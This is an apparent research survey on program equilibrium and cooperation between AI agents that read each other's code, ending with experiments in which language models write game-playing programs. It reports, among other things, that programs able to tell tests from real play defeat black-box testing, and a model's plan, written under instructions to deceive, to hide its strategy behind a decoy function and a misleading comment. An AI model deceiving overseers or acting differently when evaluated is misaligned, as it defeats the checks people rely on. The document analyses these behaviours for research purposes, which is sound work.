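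This requirement has many consequences. If the agent kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for larger and larger n, a trader could sell one share of each statement. About a tenth of the shares would pay out $1, so the trader would make about 10 cents per share on average, forever. So the price must approach 10 cents if there is no quick way to predict the digits. Similarly, if the agent kept giving 80% to both "this program returns 0" and "this program returns 1", for one program after another, a trader could sell both shares for $1.60 and never have to pay more than $1. The agent therefore learns that the two statements can't both be true, even for programs that nobody has finished running.

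A logical inductor could apply this to other agents' programs too. If a program cooperates in a pattern that a fast program could describe, the inductor's probabilities come to follow that pattern, often long before the inductor could check the individual cases. It also learns what its own current probabilities are, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

The main theorem of *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states that a computable logical inductor exists whatever process supplies the proofs. A logical inductor is a step closer to practice than a reflective oracle, because a program can finish calculating its prices for any given day. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and the available bounds on how fast its beliefs improve are poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human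 Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

The logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about a single match between two programs. A trader can make only a limited profit from any finite number of bad prices, so an agent can be badly wrong for the first billion days and still be a logical inductor. The theorem about two DUPOCs does cover one-shot games, but only for k above an unknown threshold.

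### Hypotheses that promise rewards

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical statements but does not choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a theory of choice for agents that cannot finish every calculation. The agent faces a sequence of decisions and considers hypotheses that each recommend an action and predict its reward. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high rewards prove accurate.

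Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between 5 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is a 7. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts a payoff of 90 cents, but tests soon show that the payoff is lower. Another recommends the ticket and correctly predicts an average payoff of 10 cents, so the agent should take the ticket. The agent never has to calculate a digit or assign a consistent set of probabilities to all of arithmetic.

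The same approach applies when the outcome depends on another agent. Oesterheld and colleagues note that assuming an agent can work out every logical truth leads to contradictions when its environment contains a description of it, as happens when other players predict it. An agent that judges hypotheses by their results does not need this assumption.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies that several such agents can converge to when they play each other. The Prisoner's Dilemma suggests why more than one outcome is possible. Suppose two identical agents mostly cooperate, and both sometimes test the hypothesis "defect and get 3". If they test it in exactly the same rounds, each gets 0, so the hypothesis fails and they go back to cooperating. If they test it in different rounds, the defector meets a cooperator and gets 3, so the hypothesis holds and both have reason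 to defect more often. Once both usually defect, a test of "cooperate and get 2" yields −1, so that hypothesis fails too.

This is also a guarantee about the long run. It requires an agent to test a hypothesis infinitely often but sets no deadline for the tests, so an agent could satisfy it and still ignore a good hypothesis for a very long time.

### Agents that predict themselves

The agents that use reflective oracles predict everything except their own action, which they treat as a choice made from outside. Some recent work drops this separation. Wyeth and colleagues apply their results to Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent from 2023 that is uncertain about its own policy. It picks each action by predicting what it will do afterwards, instead of planning all its later moves. The researchers show that with a reflective oracle, the policies the agent considers possible for itself can include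 its actual one.

Meulemans and colleagues base a theory of cooperation on self-prediction. Their embedded Bayesian agents have hypotheses about universes, each of which includes the agent, its environment and any other agents. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its choice can serve as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two AI systems may be similar because they come from the same base model or have independently found the same solution to a problem.

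This changes the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent does, and q the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent defects. As with programs that read each other's code, cooperating is better when p exceeds q by more than 1/3. But here p differs from q only because similar agents tend to choose alike, not because either player responds to the other's choice. For exact copies, p is 1 and q is 0, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 0.

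Choosing this way is called evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist would object that the agent's choice doesn't affect the copy's, so defecting gains 1 whatever the copy does. But when exact copies run the same calculation on the same input, the evidential forecast is accurate, and each gets 2, whereas two causal reasoners would each get 0. The objection is stronger when the players are only similar, because the agent may overestimate how much its own choice reveals about the other player's.

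Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its own beliefs, including how it thinks its choices correlate with those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is the best one given the agents' true similarities. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium, and to an embedded equilibrium only under additional conditions.

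The difference affects how much to trust the cooperation. An agent that wrongly expects a stranger to cooperate gets −1 and can learn from that. But an agent that always cooperates never sees what others do when it defects, so nothing corrects a mistaken q. Two agents could keep cooperating because they believe in a correlation that doesn't exist, and would stop if one of them found this out.

The theory also gives a reason to expect some correlation from the start. Its agents use a Solomonoff prior, which gives higher probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe in which two agents run the same program has a shorter description than one in which they run different programs, because the description includes the program only once. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. However, the amount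 may be very small, and cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires a gap of more than 1/3 between p and q.

To give these agents a grain of truth, the paper introduces the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that can consistently reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. The paper proves that this alternative to the reflective oracle exists, but it is far from a program one could run, since even ordinary prediction with a Solomonoff prior is uncomputable and programs can only approximate it.

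Meulemans and colleagues nevertheless see a likeness between embedded Bayesian agents and current AI agents, whose underlying models predict both actions and observations. The likeness is only partial because, as they describe it, developers typically start with the predictive model and then train it to repeat whatever earned rewards in the past, whereas an embedded Bayesian agent would use its predictions to plan. An agent trained this way might still cooperate with its copies, but the convergence theorem would not explain why.

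## Partial transparency and similarity

Partial transparency covers every case between a complete view of another agent's program and no view at all. Agents often have this kind of partial knowledge. A company may hear rumours of a rival's plans, and an AI system may know only that it is dealing with another system built on the same base model.

Suppose both players intend to cooperate, and A considers defecting instead. B notices the switch in time with probability q and then defects too. Otherwise B cooperates as planned. A gets 0 if B notices and 3 if B does not, so defecting gives A 3(1 − q) on average, while cooperating gives 2. A has no reason to switch if 3(1 − q) is at most 2, so cooperation can survive if q is at least 1/3.

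### Players who may give themselves away

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call such players translucent. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and the firm that is sued pays a larger penalty p. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision may leak. If a firm thinks a decision to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would then sue as well, suing changes its payoff by r − pε on average, so it does better not to sue when pε is greater than r. With r = 1 and p = 3, every payoff is 2 lower than in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, and ε again has to exceed 1/3. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

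In a program game, every player can read the programs. A translucent player only needs beliefs about how the others would respond if it changed its plan. Ordinary game theory assumes the others would not respond. Halpern and Pass considered treating leaks as extra moves in the game, but a response to a leak could also leak, and so on without end. It would also be unclear what a player "intends" to do if every leak could change the plan.

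If players may hold any beliefs about these responses, fewer choices count as irrational. Halpern and Pass replace ordinary dominance with minimax domination, a much stronger test in which one strategy rules out another only if its worst payoff is higher than the other's best. The worst payoff from defecting is 0 and the best from cooperating is 2, so cooperation survives. Defection also survives, because a player is free to believe that nobody would notice.

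The test does give a definite answer in some games. Suppose two players each name a number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named the higher one receives an extra 0.5. Naming 1 yields at most 1, and naming anything else yields at least 1.5, so neither player names 1. Once 1 is ruled out, naming 2 yields at most 2 and naming anything higher yields at least 2.5. The same reasoning rules out each number in turn until only 10 is left.

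This requires each player to believe that the other is rational and would stay rational even if the first player changed plans, that the other believes the same, and so on. Critch and colleagues think this may be unrealistic for current systems and institutions, but suggest that the theory could still be a reason to design more translucent ones.

### Why people cooperate with strangers

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses translucency to explain why people often cooperate in one-shot games with strangers. In its model, a player intends to cooperate and expects the other player to cooperate with probability β. The player also believes that if they switched to defecting, the other would notice with probability α and then defect too. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, the expected payoff is βb − c from cooperating and (1 − α)βb from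 defecting, so cooperating is better when αβb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the product αβ must exceed 1/3. A player who thinks the other is as likely to defect as to cooperate needs α to be above 2/3. If β is 1/3 or less, no amount of translucency makes cooperation worthwhile.

The condition fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger or the cost smaller. It can also explain why people give more in larger groups. Suppose each of N players can keep a dollar or put it in a pool, and every dollar in the pool returns 50 cents to each player. A player who keeps the dollar gains 50 cents. But each of the other N − 1 players may notice and withhold a dollar they would have given, which costs the player 0.5αβ(N − 1) dollars on average. If αβ is 0.2, giving becomes worthwhile once the group has six members.

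In an anonymous experiment run on computers, though, nobody can see a player change plans. Capraro and Halpern argue that people carry over beliefs from everyday life, where others can learn their plans from facial expressions and gossip. They cite evidence that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and that pictures of watching eyes make people give more.

This explanation is plausible, but the effects of costs and benefits aren't specific evidence for translucency, because someone who cares about the other player would respond to them in the same way. The explanation also depends on players overestimating the chance of detection. If the true chance is 0, a player who discovers this can gain by defecting, so this kind of cooperation may not last among players who learn quickly.

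### One number for how alike two programs are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues study programs that learn very little about each other. As Duclaux and colleagues describe the setting, each program sees a single number measuring how similar the two programs are and uses it to set its probability of cooperating. Unlike in the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, the response to similarity is part of the submitted program, so submitting a different program may change what the opponent does.

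Suppose the number runs from 0 for identical programs to 1 for completely different ones, and both players submit the rule "cooperate if the difference is at most 0.1". Two copies of this rule cooperate. If DefectBot differs from the rule by more than 0.1, a player who switches to it gets 0 instead of 2. Adding a comment to the code ruins cooperation between CliqueBots, but it need not do so here, because the rule tolerates small differences.

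That tolerance is also a weakness. Changing one character of a program's rule could make the program defect every time. If the number measures differences in the text, the altered program still looks almost identical, and it gets 3. The measure has to respond to any change that would make defection profitable.

Measurement errors raise the standard further. Suppose both programs see the same reading, and with probability f it gives a false alarm, making two copies look too different. The copies average 2(1 − f), while a defector exposed with probability q averages 3(1 − q). Cooperation is in equilibrium only if q is at least (1 + 2f)/3. This minimum is 1/3 with no false alarms and 0.4 with false alarms in 10% of matches.

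### Learning with visible parameters

Developers don't write a neural network's behaviour as rules. They adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, in many small steps. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, adapt the program game to this kind of agent. In their simplest model, each player has one parameter, θ, between −5 and 5. Player A cooperates with probability

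p_A = σ(θ_A + γθ_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

and player B cooperates with probability p_B = σ(θ_B + γθ_A). The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The number γ, called the coupling, measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's parameter. When γ is 0, each player's behaviour depends only on their own parameter, as in the ordinary game.

Both players learn by selfish gradient ascent, which means that each repeatedly moves their own parameter a little in whichever direction raises their own expected payoff. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, A's expected payoff is 3p_B − p_A. A small increase in θ_A raises p_A at the rate p_A(1 − p_A) and p_B at the rate γp_B(1 − p_B), so A's payoff changes at the rate

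3γp_B(1 − p_B) − p_A(1 − p_A).

If both parameters start at 0, both probabilities are 1/2 and this rate is (3γ − 1)/4. The players therefore move towards cooperation if γ is above 1/3 and towards defection if it is below.

The threshold is again 1/3 because cooperating still costs A 1 and B's cooperation is still worth 3 to A.

Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. Todorov and colleagues show that the general threshold is

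γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S),

provided the denominator is positive. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, this gives 3/7. They simulated learning from 20 random starting points near the middle for each of 100 values of γ, and the switch to cooperation came close to the predicted value.

The threshold describes only the direction in which learning starts. Suppose γ is 0.7 and both parameters have reached their limit of 5, where both players almost always cooperate. If A's parameter drops to −4.3, A cooperates 31% of the time and B still cooperates 88% of the time. A's average payoff is then about 2.33 instead of 2. Gradient ascent never reaches this point because small steps down from 5 lower A's payoff. Todorov and colleagues found the same failure at γ = 0.7 with their own payoffs, where a player could gain about 1 by moving away from the limit.

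With γ = 1.5, no such jump benefits the player who makes it, and full cooperation at the limit is an equilibrium. This coupling is strong, however, because each player's parameter affects the other's behaviour more than the player's own. The model also builds the coupling in, so a player cannot decide to stop responding to the other.

In a further experiment, Todorov and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network that gives separate weights to a player's own parameter and the other player's. The ratio of the second weight to the first replaces γ. When the players also learned these weights, they reached cooperation if the ratio started at 1.5, but not reliably if both weights started at 0. A network may therefore be able to respond cooperatively to other agents but fail to learn to do so.

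### Programs that read beliefs

Todorov and colleagues let each player see the other's parameter exactly. Duclaux and colleagues limit what a program learns about its opponent. Both players choose from a fixed, finite library of programs, and each program receives a belief, a probability distribution over the library, instead of its opponent's code.

A transparency map, written τ, determines these beliefs. If player 2 submits p₂, then player 1's program runs on τ(p₂), so the outcome is

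(p₁(τ(p₂)), p₂(τ(p₁))).

Under full transparency, τ(p₂) assigns probability 1 to p₂, and the model becomes the usual program game. If τ gives the same belief whatever program the opponent submits, choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the ordinary game. Duclaux and colleagues treat τ as something a designer can control, for instance by deciding what AI systems may find out about each other.

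The programs also need a rule for acting on uncertain beliefs. Each one works out what it would do against every candidate, adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a number called its caution. For DUPOC(k), this gives

```
def TauDUPOC_k(belief):
    total = 0
    for candidate in belief:
        if proof_search(k, "candidate returns C when certain that it faces TauDUPOC_k"):
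            total = total + belief[candidate]
    if total >= caution:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Suppose the caution is 0.8, and the belief assigns probability 0.5 to another copy, 0.35 to CooperateBot and 0.15 to DefectBot. The program can prove that the first two cooperate, so it cooperates because their total probability, 0.85, exceeds 0.8. If the opponent is really DefectBot, the program gets −1. Unlike DUPOC, it can lose to a defector, because sound proofs about the candidates don't guarantee that the belief is accurate. The program also evaluates each candidate as if that candidate were certain whom it faced, but the real opponent is acting on an uncertain belief too.

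### When information about the opponent makes no difference

Some information cannot support cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if the player can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees. More exactly, for every program the player might submit, every belief it might receive and every action, the library must contain another program that responds to that belief with that action and gives the opponent the same belief as the original program does.

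If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of the pure equilibria, in which each player submits one definite program, are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. For example, two programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma are not in equilibrium. Player A can replace their program with a look-alike that defects. B's program receives the same belief as before and still cooperates, so A gets 3. Two DefectBots are in equilibrium under every transparency map because they ignore their beliefs.

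Black-box testing is a practical example of partial transparency. If B sees only how A's program behaves on a set of test inputs, A can change the program's behaviour on all other inputs without B noticing. Testing deters defection only if the program cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test. AI systems that recognise evaluations are a concern for the same reason.

The theorem does not cover equilibria in which players choose programs at random. Duclaux and colleagues also leave open whether giving programs more information always preserves the outcomes they could sustain with less. It might not, because the extra information also changes the programs' inputs.

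### Eight programs with full transparency

For their experiments, Duclaux and colleagues use a library of eight programs and the payoffs of the usual Prisoner's Dilemma. Four are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. The other four run their opponent against simple programs:

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | Run the opponent against CooperateBot and copy its action |
| DBot | Run the opponent against DefectBot and do the opposite |
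| OBot | Cooperate only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defect if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperate if it cooperates with CooperateBot or MirrorBot |

Players may choose programs at random, so there can be infinitely many equilibria. An exact algorithm finds the extreme ones, the corner points from which all the others follow by mixing. Under full transparency there are 21, in three separate groups:

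| Group | Extreme equilibria | Chance that both cooperate | Each player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | 1 | 11/18 | 1.5 |
| Full defection | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the partly cooperative equilibrium, each player submits CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. In the fully cooperative equilibria, players submit only CooperateBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot, and in each of these equilibria both players submit DUPOC with probability at least 1/9.

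The figure of 1/9 follows from the payoffs of two possible intruders, DefectBot and OBot. Let c, d and t be the probabilities of CooperateBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot, which sum to 1. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and 0 from the others, so it gains nothing if 3c is at most 2, which means d + t must be at least 1/3. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DUPOC, so it gains nothing if 2c + 3t is at most 2, which means t can be at most 2d. Together, these conditions require 3d to be at least 1/3, so d is at least 1/9. TitForTatBot can help deter DefectBot, but OBot exploits it, and only DUPOC deters OBot.

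To test whether programs would reach an equilibrium, Duclaux and colleagues simulated large populations under replicator dynamics, in which programs meet at random and a program's share grows when its payoff is above the average. All 1,000 populations with random starting shares reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. CooperateBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot survived together in 955 of them. DUPOC survived in all 1,000, with a final share of at least 15%.

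These runs began with every program present, usually in substantial numbers. They show that cooperation tends to take over such a mixed population, but not that a few DUPOCs could take over one made up almost entirely of DefectBots.

### Eight programs with partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by giving each program a probabilistic belief about which program its opponent submitted, with more weight on programs similar to the real one. A candidate at distance x from the real program has probability proportional to e^(−x/T). As T increases from small to very large values, the belief goes from being concentrated on the real program to being spread almost evenly over the library.

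The behavioural distance between two programs is the number of opponents in the library against which they act differently. The syntactic distance compares the structure of their source code. The transparency level puts both distances on one scale. It is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a random draw from the belief would remove on average. With eight equally likely programs there are 3 bits of uncertainty, so at a level of 0.48 a draw would remove 1.44 bits on average.

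For each level of caution, they looked for the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists:

| Caution | Threshold, behavioural distance | Threshold, syntactic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at the threshold is abrupt. With behavioural distance and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 yields mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. The same happens at the other levels of caution. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural distance, where they cycle endlessly and both players cooperate about 20% of the time.

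The change is so sudden because the library is small and the decision rule uses a threshold. As transparency rises, each total either reaches the caution or does not, so the eight programs change their actions at only a limited number of points. A larger library, or programs whose probability of cooperating rises gradually, might produce a smoother change.

More transparency is not always more useful. Up to a caution of 0.7, syntactic information supports cooperation at a lower level than behavioural information does, but at 0.8 and 0.9 behavioural information supports it at the lower level. The theorem on undetectable deviations implies a more extreme case. In a library of 2,000 programs made up of 1,000 pairs, where the two members of a pair always act oppositely, information that identifies the pair but not the member removes about 91% of the uncertainty. The only pure equilibrium outcome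 in the Prisoner's Dilemma is still mutual defection.

The beliefs in the experiment also contain more information than the percentages alone show. Every program is at distance 0 from itself, and no two of the eight are at distance 0 from each other, so the most likely candidate is the real opponent at every transparency level above 0. A program could therefore identify its opponent by picking the most likely candidate, but those in the experiment can only add up probabilities and compare the total with their caution. The thresholds apply to programs that use their beliefs in this way, and a cleverer program might cooperate safely well below them.

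### Other libraries and unsettled matches

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the full-transparency analysis with three other libraries. All had the same three groups of outcomes, in which the probability of mutual cooperation was 1, 11/18 or 0.

| Library | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|
| Seven programs, without CUPOD | 100% |
| The original eight | 100% |
| Ten, with two "troll" programs added | 97.5% |
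| Twelve, with CIMCIC and DIMDID added as well | 100% |

The trolls are CupodTrollBot and its counterpart DupocTrollBot. DupocTrollBot defects only against DUPOC, so DefectBot earns 3 against it and DUPOC earns 0. Where DUPOC has become rare and almost all the other agents are DefectBot or OBot, DUPOC earns a positive payoff only when it meets its own copies. When the simulation stopped, 23 of the 1,000 populations were still at full defection.

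Adding CIMCIC and DIMDID, which defects if it proves that its own defection implies its opponent's, restored full cooperation in every population. CIMCIC and DUPOC both survived in all of them. DUPOC is not essential when CIMCIC is available, because two CIMCICs cooperate with each other and no program can exploit CIMCIC. The minimum of 1/9 therefore applies only to the smaller libraries.

The results also depend on two unsettled matches, DUPOC against DBot and DUPOC against EBot. On the usual assumption that DUPOC's proof is too long, DUPOC defects and its opponent cooperates. If the proof is short enough, both cooperate. Under full transparency, this change makes little difference: two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, and 959 of the 1,000 populations still reach full cooperation.

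It matters more under partial transparency. If the proofs fit, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, and populations still reach it. But at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, then disappear and return as transparency rises. Duclaux and colleagues therefore claim a single threshold for each level of caution only under their usual assumption, which could be false.

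## Programs written by people and by language models

Duclaux and colleagues chose every program in their libraries themselves, whereas entrants in a contest have to guess what other people will write. In 2013 members of the discussion forum LessWrong held a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament for programs that could read each other's source code. It drew 21 entries, and the three with the highest scores chose their actions at random without reading their opponents' code.

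### The 2013 tournament

Each entry was a function in Scheme, a programming language that makes it easy to handle other programs as data. It received its opponent's text, had ten seconds to return C or D, and played every other entry once. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff of a cooperator, and its opponent got the payoff it would have had against a defector. Many entries simulated their opponents using `eval`, a Scheme command that runs a piece of text as a program.

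According to *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, Margaret Sy won with 39 points, using a program that defected about 80% of the time. Two programs that in effect tossed a fair coin came second and third. Luck had a lot to do with this. Three entries simply cooperated with everybody, and they scored 24, 26 and 28. A commenter later ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores:

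| Entry | Original score | Average of 100 reruns | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated with CooperateBots, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | Defected in every match of the original run |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | Defected at random, 80% of the time |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | Tossed a coin |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | Tossed a coin |

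Programs that examined their opponents beat the random ones on average, but cooperation contributed little to this. Quinn's program cooperated with the CooperateBots because Quinn hoped to fool opponents that would test it against a CooperateBot before deciding. Its nine-second wait was another trick, which would make an opponent that simulated the program twice run out of time and get 0 instead of the 1 it would have got from mutual defection. The wait didn't add to Quinn's own score, but lowering everyone else's score helps in a contest with one prize. The entrants were therefore not quite playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player cares only about their own payoff.

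selbram had expected to cooperate a good deal. The program was meant to copy its opponent's simulated action, after a check designed to catch opponents that didn't simulate others properly. Few of the other entries were of the kind selbram had in mind.

Random programs benefit from being able to act differently in a simulation and in the real match. An opponent might simulate one, see it cooperate and decide to cooperate too, but the random program might then defect. In principle, the opponent can easily defend against this by defecting, since a program that ignores its opponent can't punish defection. One commenter said afterwards that they would have worked out such a defence if they had expected so much randomness.

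Other entries relied on the wording of their opponents' code. SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, which finished last, cooperated with selbram's program because that program's text contained the word "quine". It would also have cooperated with DefectBot, because DefectBot's text contained none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". A proposal in the discussion thread *Prisoners dilemma with visible source code* was more sensible. All entrants would begin their programs with the same 117 characters, which would make each program cooperate with any other that began the same way. They could write anything after that. This is a looser version of CliqueBot, and it likewise works only among people who have agreed on the text.

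One entrant did adapt PrudentBot, using simulation in place of proof. The program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used `eval`. The entrant had also removed the test against DefectBot, fearing that other programs would punish any program that exploited a CooperateBot. That test would have let the program exploit the three CooperateBots in the tournament.

These results are weak evidence about what code-reading programs can achieve, because the prize was half a bitcoin, then worth about $50, and many entrants didn't know Scheme. But the theorems about FairBot and PrudentBot evidently did little to help people who had a few evenings to write a working program.

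A follow-up tournament in 2014 avoided the problem of reading code by letting programs run each other but not view each other's source. The organiser, tetronian2, had them play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A reader of *Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament* objected that simulation reveals much less than source code does and makes strategies like CliqueBot impossible. tetronian2 conceded that the contest was probably not about program equilibrium. Eleven programs took part, and at least one played a variant of tit for tat without using simulation.

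### Can language models read a strategy?

Language models can now read and write code far faster than the 2013 entrants could. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested how well models read code, using SPARC, a benchmark of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each between 23 and 278 lines long. The model sees one program's code and answers yes or no to whether the program will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran each program to find the right answer.

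A model might answer from a program's name or the comments in its code. The researchers therefore made a masked version, with no comments and meaningless class names, and an obfuscated version that also replaced variable and function names with random strings. They tested twelve models. Some results follow, as percentages of correct answers. All but o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length by default, were told to think step by step.

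| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

The model Mistral Small got 40.2% of the original programs right without step-by-step thinking and 79.7% with it. Models did worse on the 85 programs that use random numbers than on the 154 that don't.

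Always giving the more common answer, without reading the code, would be right at least half the time, so 40.2% is below that baseline and a score in the eighties is less impressive than it may look. With 239 programs, chance alone can also move a score by two or three points. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the effect of obfuscation as minor, which is fair for the strongest models, but GPT-4.1 Nano lost 13 points and Qwen 2.5 (7B) lost nearly 10, so the weaker models seem to have relied partly on names.

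Even when a program is obfuscated, a model may be remembering it rather than reasoning about it. The 239 programs come from the Axelrod library. *An iterated prisoners dilemma on github* (Knight, 2015) announced the library and invited the public to add strategies, so the models may well have seen its code in training. Renaming everything in tit for tat leaves its structure intact, so a model could still recognise the rule of copying the opponent's last move. Recognising the rule helps if the opponent really is tit for tat, but it can mislead the model if somebody has added a line that makes the program defect in round 7. A better test would use small changes like this one, or programs written after the model's training ended.

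SPARC's question also leaves out much of what a player needs to know. CooperateBot, tit for tat and grim trigger all cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates, so the right answer for all three is yes, even though CooperateBot is exploitable and the other two retaliate. PrudentBot has a second condition to tell such opponents apart. And because SPARC's imagined opponent is so simple, the question doesn't test whether the model can predict what one program does when it reads another that is reading it.

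### Programs that models write for each other

In their main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two copies of Kimi K2 write programs that played each other. Each copy first described a strategy in ordinary language and then turned it into Python. The programs played ten rounds, and each could read the other's current code while it ran. Each copy then received the results and its opponent's last program, and wrote a new program. A run had ten of these cycles, and the researchers did ten runs for each pairing.

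The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid that holds one red and one blue coin. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points. Both players do best if each collects only coins of their own colour.

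The model's instructions came in three versions, all of which told it to maximise its score. The cooperative version added that it should do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving the opponent, and should defend itself if necessary. The deceptive version invited it to mislead the opponent wherever that would help. The third version mentioned neither cooperation nor deception.

All three types earned most when paired with the cooperative type, which the other two exploited only moderately. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified how each new program responded to the opponent's previous one. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and sometimes copied the opponent's ideas. Deceptive agents made the most attempts to exploit the opponent and were the only ones to use feints often. Only 9.9% of the programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

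In both games, the programs examined their opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less later. The models still read the old code between matches, but the programs they wrote increasingly responded to the history of play. The programs became simpler in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the models mostly settled on variants of tit for tat, but in the Coin Game the programs became more complex until the last cycle.

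This makes it hard to attribute the cooperation to the programs' access to each other's code. Tit for tat sustained cooperation in Axelrod's tournaments without such access, and it can do the same over ten rounds. A one-shot game would have been a stricter test, because a program could respond to its opponent only by reading the opponent's code.

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing that. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 for programs that cooperate with opponents whose code looks similar, using simple tools such as keyword searches to judge similarity. Two copies of the model wrote their programs independently, so the texts differed, which would have stopped CliqueBots from cooperating. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated 305 times out of 306. However, the instructions also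 suggested starting cooperatively and using tit for tat whenever the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that did only this would also cooperate, so the figures don't show how often comparing the texts changed the outcome.

### A deceptive plan and an honest program

One program from the Coin Game shows how a model's intentions can differ from what its code reveals. A deceptive agent wrote it in the ninth cycle, when facing an opponent that always walked towards the most convenient coin. The agent's written plan was to consider each of its own moves, simulate the opponent's reply, and pick the move with the best result. To hide this, it planned to include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule but had no effect on its moves, and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule.

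The finished program looks one step ahead as planned, but the decoy and the misleading comment are missing, so anyone who reads Python can see the simulation. One likely reason for the omissions is that the instructions for the coding stage told the model to write only the function, without comments.

The code therefore shows what this program does but is a poor guide to why the model wrote it. Only the plan mentions deception. The opponent never saw the plan, but GPT-4o did, so some of the feints it counted may have been in the plans more than in the code. The deceptive programs were also written under instructions to deceive, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often a model would deceive unprompted. The same model wrote the cooperative, deceptive and purely score-maximising programs, so a cooperative program is evidence of its instructions at least as much as of the model's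 own tendencies. Nor does a cooperative program bind the model, since a new program can replace it in the next cycle.

### What "approximate program equilibrium" means here

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used replicator dynamics, as Duclaux and colleagues did, to ask which type of agent would survive in the long run. They measured the average payoff of each type against each other type. If A is the table of these payoffs and x lists the three types' shares of the population, type i's share changes at the rate

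xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx),

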